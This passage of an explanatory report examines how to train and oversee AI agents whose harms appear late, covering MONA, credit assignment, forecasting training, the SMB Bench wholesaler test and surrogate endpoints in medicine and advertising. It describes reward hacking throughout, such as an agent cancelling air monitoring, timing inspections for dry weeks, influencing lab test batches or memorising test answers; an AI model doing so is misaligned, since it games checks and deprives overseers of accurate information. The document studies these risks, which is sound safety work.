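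Neither team compares the two methods on the same task, so the dispute still depends partly on judging which mistakes are easier to fix. Hindsight looks better if the main danger is a persuasive AI and the simulated outcome covers everything that matters. If the outcome can look good while hiding a serious fault, foresight has the advantage, provided the overseer can judge each step.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to form an approval, ranging from pure prediction to the real outcome, and expect safety to fall roughly in that order. The table applies them to the sealant example, with a foreman as the overseer.

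| Basis for approval | In the sealant example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | The foreman approves an order only if it would help the foreman finish the job personally | Rules out good plans that the foreman couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of usefulness | The foreman judges whether the order will help, given that the agent will carry on | The agent can mislead the foreman about the order |
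| A stronger forecaster | A research team or prediction market forecasts the result | Forecasters may predict a high rating without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| A simulation that the overseer completes | The foreman takes over after the order and finishes a simulated job | The agent can nudge the foreman into completing a hack |
| A simulation that the agent completes | The agent finishes the simulated job | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
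| The real outcome | The firm waits 90 days and rates the job | Identical to ordinary training |

The MONA experiments with language models used the overseer's prediction of usefulness. Hindsight simulation most resembles the simulation that the overseer completes, because a simulated person takes the later actions.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned a memorised answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge. If the building firm treats a whole year's purchasing plan as one step, the agent can hide a lot in it.

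MONA also prevents agents from learning good strategies whose value people can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have marked it down, so a MONA agent would not have learned it.

MONA can do more than copy people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval measures how well an expert would do from the resulting position, the trained agent scores at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that leaves the expert best placed. But ordinary training can go on improving a strategy well beyond this level, with good or bad results.

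The overseer also has to forecast more. In ordinary training, the reward can depend on whether a supplier accepts the agent's offer, while a MONA overseer has to judge the offer when the agent makes it.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because they thought the systems of the time were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first. They expected this advice to change once developers could no longer count on noticing and fixing reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to find them all. Late harms seem to fit that exception, because no monitor can observe them within the feedback window. But MONA would help only where the agent reaches the harm through several steps.

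### Ordering the sealant

MONA is called far-sighted because the overseer looks ahead, but its protection depends on how many actions cause the harm, not on how long the harm takes to appear. Ordering a toxic sealant is a single action, though the harm appears twelve years later. If the overseer approves the order because the sealant is cheap and sets quickly, MONA does not correct the mistake.

MONA does remove the reward for schemes around the order. Under ordinary training, an agent might learn to cancel air monitoring because fewer alarms lead to better 90-day ratings. Under MONA, cancelling the monitors earns only the approval the overseer gives at the time. This could matter long after the 90 days, because without monitors it would take longer to detect the sealant breaking down.

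An overseer who predicts consequences can also give a distant harm its full weight. Suppose the cheap sealant saves $100 a job and poisoning a flat would cost $20,000. The order then breaks even if the chance of poisoning is 0.5%. At 1%, the expected loss is $200 and the overseer should refuse the order. At 0.1%, it is $20 and the order looks worthwhile. An overseer who has read the chemist's memo will put the chance far above 0.5%, while one who knows only that the ingredient is new and hard to remove from a wall might reasonably put it near 0.5%.

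If a laboratory test could reveal the harm, the overseer can commission a test before giving approval. Farquhar and colleagues allow overseers to base approval on whole research projects, even slow ones, because developers can collect approvals before training starts. But a test of the product the agent has just chosen is a small simulated outcome, and the agent might learn to influence it, for example by choosing which batch goes to the laboratory. The firm can avoid this by testing all the available products before the agent chooses.

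If the sealant breaks down through a reaction that no chemist has described, the overseer will put the chance of poisoning close to zero. The agent then orders it without any hidden aim, and the overseer approves the order. MONA will train the agent to keep buying the toxic product, just as the 90-day ratings did.

### Learning from old outcomes

MONA requires that the approval for an action never depend on what that action went on to cause. An overseer can follow this rule and still learn from earlier jobs. When the first flats become toxic after twelve years, the overseer should take that into account in judging new jobs.

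If the firm uses the news only to score new orders, the old orders keep their scores. Nothing that happened after those orders changed the agent's reward for them, so training gave it no reason to influence those events. If the firm instead lowers the old scores and retrains the agent on them, it is rewarding outcomes again, with a twelve-year delay.

How the overseer learns also matters. A chemist who discovers why the sealant broke down can warn against other products with the same ingredient. An automated overseer fitted to past ratings may have learned only which actions came before good ratings. If jobs with dry-week inspections received better ratings, it will approve dry-week bookings, and the agent will learn the hack from the approval. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using outcomes to calculate the scores for individual steps.

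The firm could reduce this risk by learning from buildings where people or unrelated agents chose the sealant, because those records would not reflect its own agent's tricks. It could also require an explanation that a person can check before an old outcome changes any approvals. The drawback is that people sometimes need to act on a pattern before they can explain it. The first strong evidence against DES was a striking difference among 40 women, and requiring a full explanation could have delayed the FDA's warning.

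Outcomes can also influence which agent the firm keeps. If the firm trains ten agents with MONA and keeps the one with the best 90-day ratings, it may pick one that happens to book inspections in dry weeks. Choosing once among ten agents selects for such tricks much more weakly than thousands of training updates based on outcomes would, but a firm that does it for every new version will gradually select for the same tricks.

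## Waiting for the real outcome

The building firm could keep a record of every order, test the air in each flat for fifteen years, and then rate its agent's choices. These ratings would count harms that nobody had predicted, because they would be based on what happened in the flats. But someone would have to work out which of many earlier decisions had caused each result, and by then the firm would have long since stopped using the model that made those decisions.

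### Finding the action responsible

Credit assignment gets harder as more actions fall between a cause and its result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a game in which an agent needs a key to get through a door. Early in training, the agent may pick up the key by luck, wander for hundreds of steps and then reach the goal. A method that gives most credit to the latest actions will reward the wandering more than picking up the key.

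A rough calculation shows how the number of flats needed grows with the number of other decisions that affect the air. Suppose the toxic sealant lowers a flat's air quality score by one point, and each of n other decisions, such as those about paint, carpets and ventilation, raises or lowers it by about one point at random. Scores will then typically vary by √n points from flat to flat. To be fairly confident that the sealant makes a difference, the firm needs about 8n flats with it and 8n without. With 10 other decisions that is 80 flats in each group, and with 1,000 it is 8,000. The delay itself adds little difficulty here, since a sealant kept alone in a sealed jar for twelve years would still be easy to identify as the source of the toxic gas.

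Reinforcement learning has two standard ways of handling delay. A Monte Carlo method waits for the final result and uses it to judge every earlier action, so chance events in between add noise to each judgement. A temporal-difference method updates its prediction at each step using its prediction at the next step. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this reduces the noise but introduces a bias that can be very slow to correct when delays are long. In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proved that the number of updates needed to correct this bias grows exponentially with the number of steps in the delay.

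Their own method trains a second network to predict the final total from the sequence of actions so far. When an action makes the prediction jump, the method moves the reward to that action. It learned much faster than the standard methods on three artificial tasks with delayed rewards. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than an ordinary method on 32 and slower on 20. But the second network learns only from completed sequences, and the first sequence for the sealant takes twelve years to complete.

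Language-model agents have the same problem within a single task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes tasks that take from 10 to more than 100 turns and end in one verdict of success or failure. A common training method gives every part of an attempt the same credit, so in a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. A verdict of success or failure also carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes.

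Collecting more records doesn't always help. Suppose the agent orders the cheap sealant only for damp bathrooms and nobody writes down which ones are damp. If the residents of those flats fall ill more often, no number of records can show whether the sealant harmed them, made no difference or even protected them. Zhang proves more generally that if a record leaves out something that affects the result, it can be impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

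The cleanest solution is to return to the same starting point, take a different action and compare the results. This is possible in a simulator, but a builder can't go back twelve years and reseal a bathroom differently. The firm's nearest equivalent would be to choose at random between acceptable sealants on some jobs and record which one it used on each.

### The lesson arrives after the model has gone

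Anthropic has announced the retirement of most of its models around a year after their release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* put retirement 12 months after release for Claude Opus 4.1 and 25 months after release for Claude Haiku 3. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 for outside developers on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about six months, as it had announced in advance (OpenAI, 2026).

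The table shows how many times a model would be replaced before a result arrives. Its last row uses the fastest release schedule Cursor described for its coding model.

| Time each model stays in use | Replacements in 5 years | Replacements in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 months | 2 | 5 |
| 12 months | 5 | 12 |
| 6 months | 10 | 24 |
| 5 hours | 8,760 | about 21,000 |

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, so it could in principle retrain an old one on a result that arrives years late. But this would achieve little if nobody used that model any more, so in practice late results are useful only for training its successors.

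That still helps if the successors face the same choice. At 40 jobs a week, a firm that learns about the sealant in year twelve avoids 2,080 toxic jobs a year for as long as the product would have stayed on sale. The firm hardly needs to train the new agent for this, since one line in the agent's instructions can forbid the product. If the manufacturer has already withdrawn the sealant, the useful lesson is which kinds of new ingredient tend to break down. Learning that would take late results from many products, along with records of the information and alternatives the agent had, in a form that a quite different model can use.

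Training successors also does not make the original agent more careful, because training can use only ratings that already exist. A builder who expects to be blamed in twelve years, by contrast, may take more care today. MONA removes an incentive for tricks, and rewarding successors for repeating old sequences of actions that ended well would bring it back.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

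Developers can avoid the wait if the outcome is already known and they hide it from the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast news events in this way:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a past date and generated a yes-or-no question about something that would happen later, using only articles from before that date.
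2. The model read information from before the date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. It did this four times.
3. A separate language model, which training did not change, read later news and decided what had happened.
4. Each of the four answers received a score, and training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring ones more likely.

If the model assigns probability p to an event, its score is log(p) when the event happens and log(1 − p) when it doesn't. This rule rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, while 90% scores −0.76 and 50% scores −0.69.

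The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and delays of a few days to several weeks. The researchers tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Training improved the model's score from 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model about seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. The trained model was also better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time.

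This method is hard to extend to twelve-year delays. The answers must not appear in the model's training text, so Turtel and colleagues used only events that happened after that text ended. The longest possible delay is therefore the time since the text ended. To train on twelve-year outcomes at the end of 2026, developers would need to start with a model trained on nothing written after 2014, which would probably be weaker because it had less training text.

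The questions also have to come from what people knew at the time. In 1930 nobody would have thought to ask whether CFCs would damage the ozone layer. A broader question, such as whether any government would restrict a given chemical within 50 years, could cover unforeseen harms. A model trained on many such questions might learn which kinds of product tend to cause harm, though it couldn't predict what the harm would be.

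In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited only a day for the real outcome. At 20:00 each evening, their system gave a model up to 500 questions about the following day, such as how hot it would get in Dallas. The model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looked up the answers, scored each stored forecast by its negative squared error, and updated the model. Three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training. On five days of questions in other formats, all three also did better than they had before training.

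Even with a one-day delay, the system could not find an answer in time for about 36% of the questions, because a website was slow to publish or an event had been postponed. Han and colleagues discarded these questions and list longer delays as an unsolved problem. A system that discarded late results about sealants would lose the results needed to judge them.

In both studies the model predicted events it had no influence over, which makes learning much easier. The temperature in Dallas is the same whatever the model predicts, so one reading can score all four of its forecasts, and would also score a forecast from a model built later. There is also no need to separate the effects of later actions. With an action, the firm sees only the result of the choice it made. If it buys the cheap sealant, it never finds out how the same flat would have fared with the expensive one.

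The firm could use this difference by training one model to forecast what happens to flats with each kind of sealant, regardless of who ordered it, and consulting that model before each purchase. The model could learn from decades of other builders' records. Its forecasts would still be skewed if builders had used the cheap product mainly in damp rooms and the records didn't mention the damp.

### A wholesaler that loses customers

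*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, which tests how well an agent learns from consequences it causes itself. A language model does the buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to passing shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants. The model starts a fresh conversation every morning and has only its own notebook and the business records to tell it about earlier days. It can check sales, compare suppliers and place orders. It can also pay for automatic cover. If a regular customer's delivery would fall short, the cover buys the missing goods from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

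Several mistakes do harm that appears later. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show how much more people would have bought. Emergency purchases use up the cash needed for later orders. In some versions of the test, a regular customer who receives less than they ordered buys less in future. After three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, the business loses two-thirds of that customer's orders.

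Each of six businesses comes in three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries don't drive customers away. In the second they do, and in the third the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical on the first day, so an agent can only find out which version it is in from what happens later.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models on these 18 tasks and scored 859 runs. They compared the models with a short program that follows a fixed buying rule. The program uses the past 14 days of sales to order enough from the cheapest supplier to last until the next delivery, plus a day and a half's reserve. It stores no notes, and its method never changes. Only three models earned more on average than the program did.

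| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Program based on expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

The researchers studied the notes and orders of nine of the models. All nine bought 5% to 42% less than the fixed rule. In 136 cases a model had written down a forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and it ran out on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed such episodes with larger orders to match the notes, the business did better by 1.3% to 2.7% of the quarter's sales.

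The gap was wider for lost customers. The nine models completed 323 runs in which short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of these (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 runs (3.7% of the 323). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on the cover until day 71.

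The 3.7% figure leaves out agents that avoided the problem from the start, because an agent that never sends short deliveries has no falling orders to explain. By day 14 in this version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every regular customer, and GPT-6 Astra had protected nearly all of those customers' orders. Notes are also an incomplete record of why a model acts. Still, there is little sign that the models responded to the consequences. They made major changes to their cover in 20% of the runs where customers reacted and in 11% of the normal runs, so many of the changes probably had other causes. Between day 14 and the end, none of the nine models increased its cover reliably more when customers were leaving than when they weren't.

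In one run, Gemini 4 Argon did credit assignment well. It had covered two of the six customers since day 2. On day 10 it noticed that those two were still ordering as much as before, while orders from the other four had fallen by about half, and it covered those four that morning. It could work out the cause because it had treated some customers differently from others. Investigators of the sealant would likewise need flats without it for comparison.

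### Training on restored mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to handle these delays. Because the simulator can recreate any earlier morning exactly, they took archived runs by stronger models, restored a morning between day 60 and day 85, and let Qwen continue from there four times. The later chance events were the same in all four attempts. An attempt scored 1 if it finished and made more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. A real builder can't make this comparison from a common starting point. Training used 64 attempts and four updates.

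Two other kinds of reward worked less well. The first scored each morning's restocking of a single product, to avoid waiting for the full result. The daily scores rose, but profit over the 90 days fell. These scores left out costs that products share, such as delivery fees. The second rewarded profit in dollars. An attempt that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made the other three attempts look good even when they had done badly.

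The final test used a business that the researchers had kept out of all the training. The trained and untrained models each ran it for 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Times it switched off customers' cover, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
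| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The $1,489 gain in profit has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The evidence for a drop in severe losses is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. If training had made no difference, at least three of the four bad quarters would still fall in the untrained group by chance about 30% of the time.

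The change in behaviour is more informative. Training mostly made the model stick to a decision. It barely changed the model's grasp of the fact that empty shelves hide demand, which the model already recognised. In the untrained model's worst quarter, one customer placed a normal onion order after a short delivery. The model concluded that shortfalls did no harm after all and switched off cover 31 times in two days, which cost it more than $4,000 in expected future orders. The researchers had found the rule about protecting customers in other businesses' records and written it into both models' instructions, so Qwen did not discover it for itself.

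Consistently protecting customers exposed another weakness in the trained model. It held too little stock, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and in some quarters it ran out of cash to pay for them.

### From 90 days to twelve years

SMB Bench separates three abilities that a single profit figure would combine: noticing a change, attributing it to one's own action, and acting on that knowledge. The models often managed the first two but failed at the third. Better detection of late harms may therefore achieve little by itself if an agent or a firm doesn't change its behavior. Similarly, asbestos was banned decades after evidence of its harm emerged.

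Harms are much easier to trace in the simulation than in real life. Customers react within weeks, the same model is still in charge, and every lost order appears in records it can search, unlike the residents' headaches in the sealant example. If agents often miss a connection under these easier conditions, they would probably miss more over twelve years. But the agents in SMB Bench also had to manage vegetable purchases. A human or AI investigator with years of data and no other work might do much better.

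The lost customers are not a late harm by the definition used here, because the score arrives after day 90 and counts them. It also subtracts an estimate of the orders the business will lose in the following 28 days. The designers could include that estimate because they had written the rule that drives customers away. A firm that knew nothing of the sealant's toxic breakdown would enter zero for future harm on day 90 of a sealant job.

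Whether the firm should wait for the real outcome depends on what it could find out sooner. If the manufacturer's chemist has already written a memo about the breakdown, waiting only exposes more residents. If an ageing test would reveal the problem, the firm can run one in several weeks instead of waiting twelve years. But if no chemist has described the reaction, waiting is the first remedy that would uncover it, because the air turns toxic whether or not anyone understands why. By then the agent would have ordered the sealant for about 25,000 jobs, and the firm would learn of the harm only if somebody was still testing the air. The firm could limit a new sealant to 1% of its jobs until the results came in, which would expose about 250 flats instead, but it would have to do the same with every new product, including the safe ones.

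## Early indicators used in place of later outcomes

The building firm might not have to wait twelve years if it could measure something sooner that predicts the result. An *early indicator* is a quantity that an overseer measures soon after an action and uses in place of the later outcome. Doctors call it a surrogate endpoint. They often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because comparing deaths takes years. Website owners judge a new design by a week or two of clicks.

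### When an indicator can replace the outcome

An indicator can predict an outcome well and still be a poor guide to what an action will do. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If a treatment has no effect on the indicator, it must also have no effect on the outcome. In practice, this requires that

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

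where Y is the outcome, S the indicator and W the treatment. Among patients with the same indicator reading, those who took the drug and those who didn't must go on to do equally well. The drug can then change the outcome only by changing the indicator.

This can fail. Suppose the firm wants to prevent illness among residents and uses leaks on day 90 as its indicator. In its old records, a resident later fell ill from mould in 10% of flats with leaks and 2% of flats without. The usual sealant leaks in 200 flats out of 1,000, so residents fall ill in 20 + 16 = 36 flats. The cheap sealant leaks in only 50, so the firm predicts illness in 5 + 19 = 24. But the cheap sealant also releases a toxic gas in year twelve, which causes illness in another 50 flats. The true figure is 74, about twice as many as with the usual sealant, although leaks fell by three-quarters.

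Prentice's condition fails because, among flats with no leak, about 2% have an illness with the usual sealant and 7% with the cheap one. As a formula,

change in outcome = b × change in indicator + d

where b is the extra risk from a leak (8 percentage points) and d is the effect that bypasses leaks (5 points). Here that gives 0.08 × (−0.15) + 0.05 = 0.038, a rise of 3.8 points. Leaks point in the wrong direction whenever d is more than 1.2 points, and no measurement of leaks can reveal d.

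Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, an indicator can also mislead when something hidden affects both it and the outcome. For example, people with more free time use a website more this week and are more likely to still use it next year. A change that increases this week's use doesn't give anyone more free time, so it may increase next year's use much less than old records would lead one to predict.

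### Combining several indicators

Measuring more indicators can capture more of the paths by which a treatment affects the later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several indicators into a single prediction. They use older records to estimate the average outcome for people with each set of early readings. They then apply that estimate to a new experiment that has only early readings, and compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

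The result equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: after allowing for known differences between people, who receives the treatment is as good as random.
- *Surrogacy*: the indicators together meet Prentice's condition.
- *Comparability*: the same early readings lead to the same average outcome in the old records and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A trial had randomly assigned 5,445 people and followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that time by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. With data from the first six quarters, the index predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early gain would last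 gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points.

The result is impressive, but the team could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results. Without those, no one can tell from the two sets of data whether the three assumptions hold. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. They also found that the comparability assumption failed by a small but statistically clear margin. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where hidden causes affect the readings, but the building firm lacks something more basic, old records of what happens to flats with the new ingredient.

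### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs to suppress the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so this early indicator was favorable from the start. It then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo.

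The trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, was stopped because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as likely on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

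Adding more indicators might not have revealed the danger, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks. Comparing deaths revealed it within months, even though the investigators couldn't explain how the drugs were killing people. An overseer who measures the outcome itself doesn't need to guess how harm will occur.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's use, argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly by extending it to people with quite different heart conditions. Even a result about an outcome carries over to a new group only to the extent that the group is comparable to the one studied.

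### Cancer drugs approved on early indicators

Since 1992 the FDA has had an accelerated approval pathway for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can sell a drug once it improves an indicator that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and must then run a confirmatory trial. For cancer drugs, the usual indicators are progression-free survival (the time before the disease worsens or the patient dies) and the share of patients whose tumours shrink. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between these indicators and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

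*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) is a follow-up study of drugs to which the FDA had granted accelerated approval. Of 46 approvals between 2013 and 2017, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024). The FDA had converted 29 approvals in total, while ten had ended in withdrawal and seven were still waiting for a decision (RAPS, 2024).

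The FDA could convert some approvals that had not shown a benefit because many confirmatory trials also relied on indicators. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, overall survival supported 40% of the 48 conversions in the wider study, and progression-free survival supported 44%. Showing that a drug first shrinks tumours and then delays their growth does not measure whether patients live longer.

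Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, checked whether evidence of longer survival emerged after conversion. Of 77 confirmatory trials, 25 had shown longer survival by the time of conversion. Over a median of five more years, a survival benefit emerged for only 7 others. The remaining 45 drug uses may include some that do extend life, since a trial can be too small or too short to detect it. But once a drug has full approval, its maker has less reason to find out. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports on a study of other cancer drugs, which received regular approval from the start based on early indicators, with no required trial to check the benefit.

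Waiting for survival data would also have shortened some patients' lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs during the early-access period. Of these, 45.3% received a drug for a use that turned out to extend survival, but all the patients together gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. Three drug uses produced 68% of that gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, about $263,000 per year of life. The early indicators could not distinguish the few very good drugs from the many with no proven effect on survival, so patients received both.

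### Advertisements that people learn to ignore

Google can earn more this week by showing more ads beside its search results. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. For example, if extra ads raised revenue by 10% at first and people later became 15% less likely to click, revenue would end up 6.5% below its original level (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935).

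Companies usually evaluate such changes with an A/B test, which randomly splits users between two versions. Running the test for longer isn't enough to measure a change in users' habits, because the group shown more advertisements also clicks differently in immediate response to what it sees. This immediate effect is often much larger than the change in habits, and it varies with the season. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the effects.

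In the simpler design, one group of users sees the normal advertisements for several months while another sees the changed ones. Then both groups see the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from habits they formed during the test.

That method produces no result until the test ends. The team therefore added a second group that saw the changed advertisements for only one day. Every morning they picked new members for this group from people who nearly always saw the normal version. On any given day, both groups saw the same advertisements, so the difference between them showed how far the long-term group's habits had shifted by then. Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off.

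*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the shift depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. The team could therefore predict the long-term effect of a new change from quality measures taken during a short test. Google used these results to change how it ranks ads, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. But their model rested on very few data points, because each took a study of about three months, and it worked much less well for changes to the page's design.

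### How often early and late results disagree

Google's case may be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Most of them thought changes rarely look good early and turn out badly, or the reverse. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It was often hard to improve on a simple early reading of the final measure, such as using this week's usage to predict later usage.

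Reversals did happen when a change affected the quality of what people saw, as in these cases that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on the site | More time than the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar posts | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
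| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |
| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | People put more effort into refining searches | They came back less often |

Microsoft's *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* explains the Bing result. People who can't find an answer search again, so if a search engine measures success by the number of searches, worse results will at first look like an improvement.

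Even when an effect keeps the same direction, its size can change a lot over time. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues note that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Estimates of the long-term effect from ordinary usage records, without random assignment, sometimes got its direction wrong.

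A 95% match over two months gives the building firm little evidence about what will happen over twelve years. Platforms also tend to stop an experiment as soon as it looks bad, so there are fewer long-term results for harmful changes than for helpful ones. Most of these studies used continued use or revenue as the final outcome, and both can rise while users are worse off.

### Early measures of harm from AI

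Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face the same problem when they adjust a model or its standing instructions. Some of the studies described earlier compare early and later measures of an AI system's effects. In the study of projects that adopted Cursor, more warnings from code checkers and greater complexity seemed to predict slower work later on, which makes those warnings a promising indicator. In the persuasion experiment, the first measurement of how far a chatbot's praise of social media shifted opinion was about two-thirds larger than the effect three weeks later.

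The studies of lost skill in colonoscopy did not measure later outcomes. Researchers would have to follow the same patients for years to find out whether a fall in unassisted detection predicts more cancers.

### Watching an indicator and rewarding it

Training adds a difficulty that CAST didn't have. The evidence linking an indicator to the outcome comes from past cases, in which the indicator usually changed for ordinary reasons. An agent rewarded for improving the indicator will search for any way to improve it, including actions that don't affect the outcome or make it worse.

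A participant in the workshop gave the example of a service where people who use it seven days after joining are likely to still be using it after 60 days. A company could raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days. More people would open the app on the right day, but few of them would have become more interested in it. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but they will stop doing so once advertisers write misleading headlines to get clicks. The researchers suggest also measuring time spent on the seller's website, which is harder to raise with a headline.

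Rewarding an agent for a good early indicator can lead to very harmful choices even if the indicator is nearly always right. A firm might test the air for fumes from 1,000 sealants on day 90. For 990 of them, a lower reading reliably means a safer product. The other ten contain an additive that soaks up fumes for the first year, so they have the lowest readings but later become toxic. If the firm chooses a sealant by colour and only watches the readings, it has a 1% chance of picking one of the ten. If it rewards its agent for the lowest reading, the agent will learn to pick one of the ten every time, even though the test is just as accurate as before.

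Rewarding an indicator can still be reasonable in some cases. Google uses its predictions of long-term effects to help rank advertisements. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. A surrogate index estimated the effect on revenue about as well as the real 18-month figures did, but choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index and the real outcome had little statistical power. A rule that picks customers from a list also has far less room to exploit an indicator than an agent that can invent new actions.

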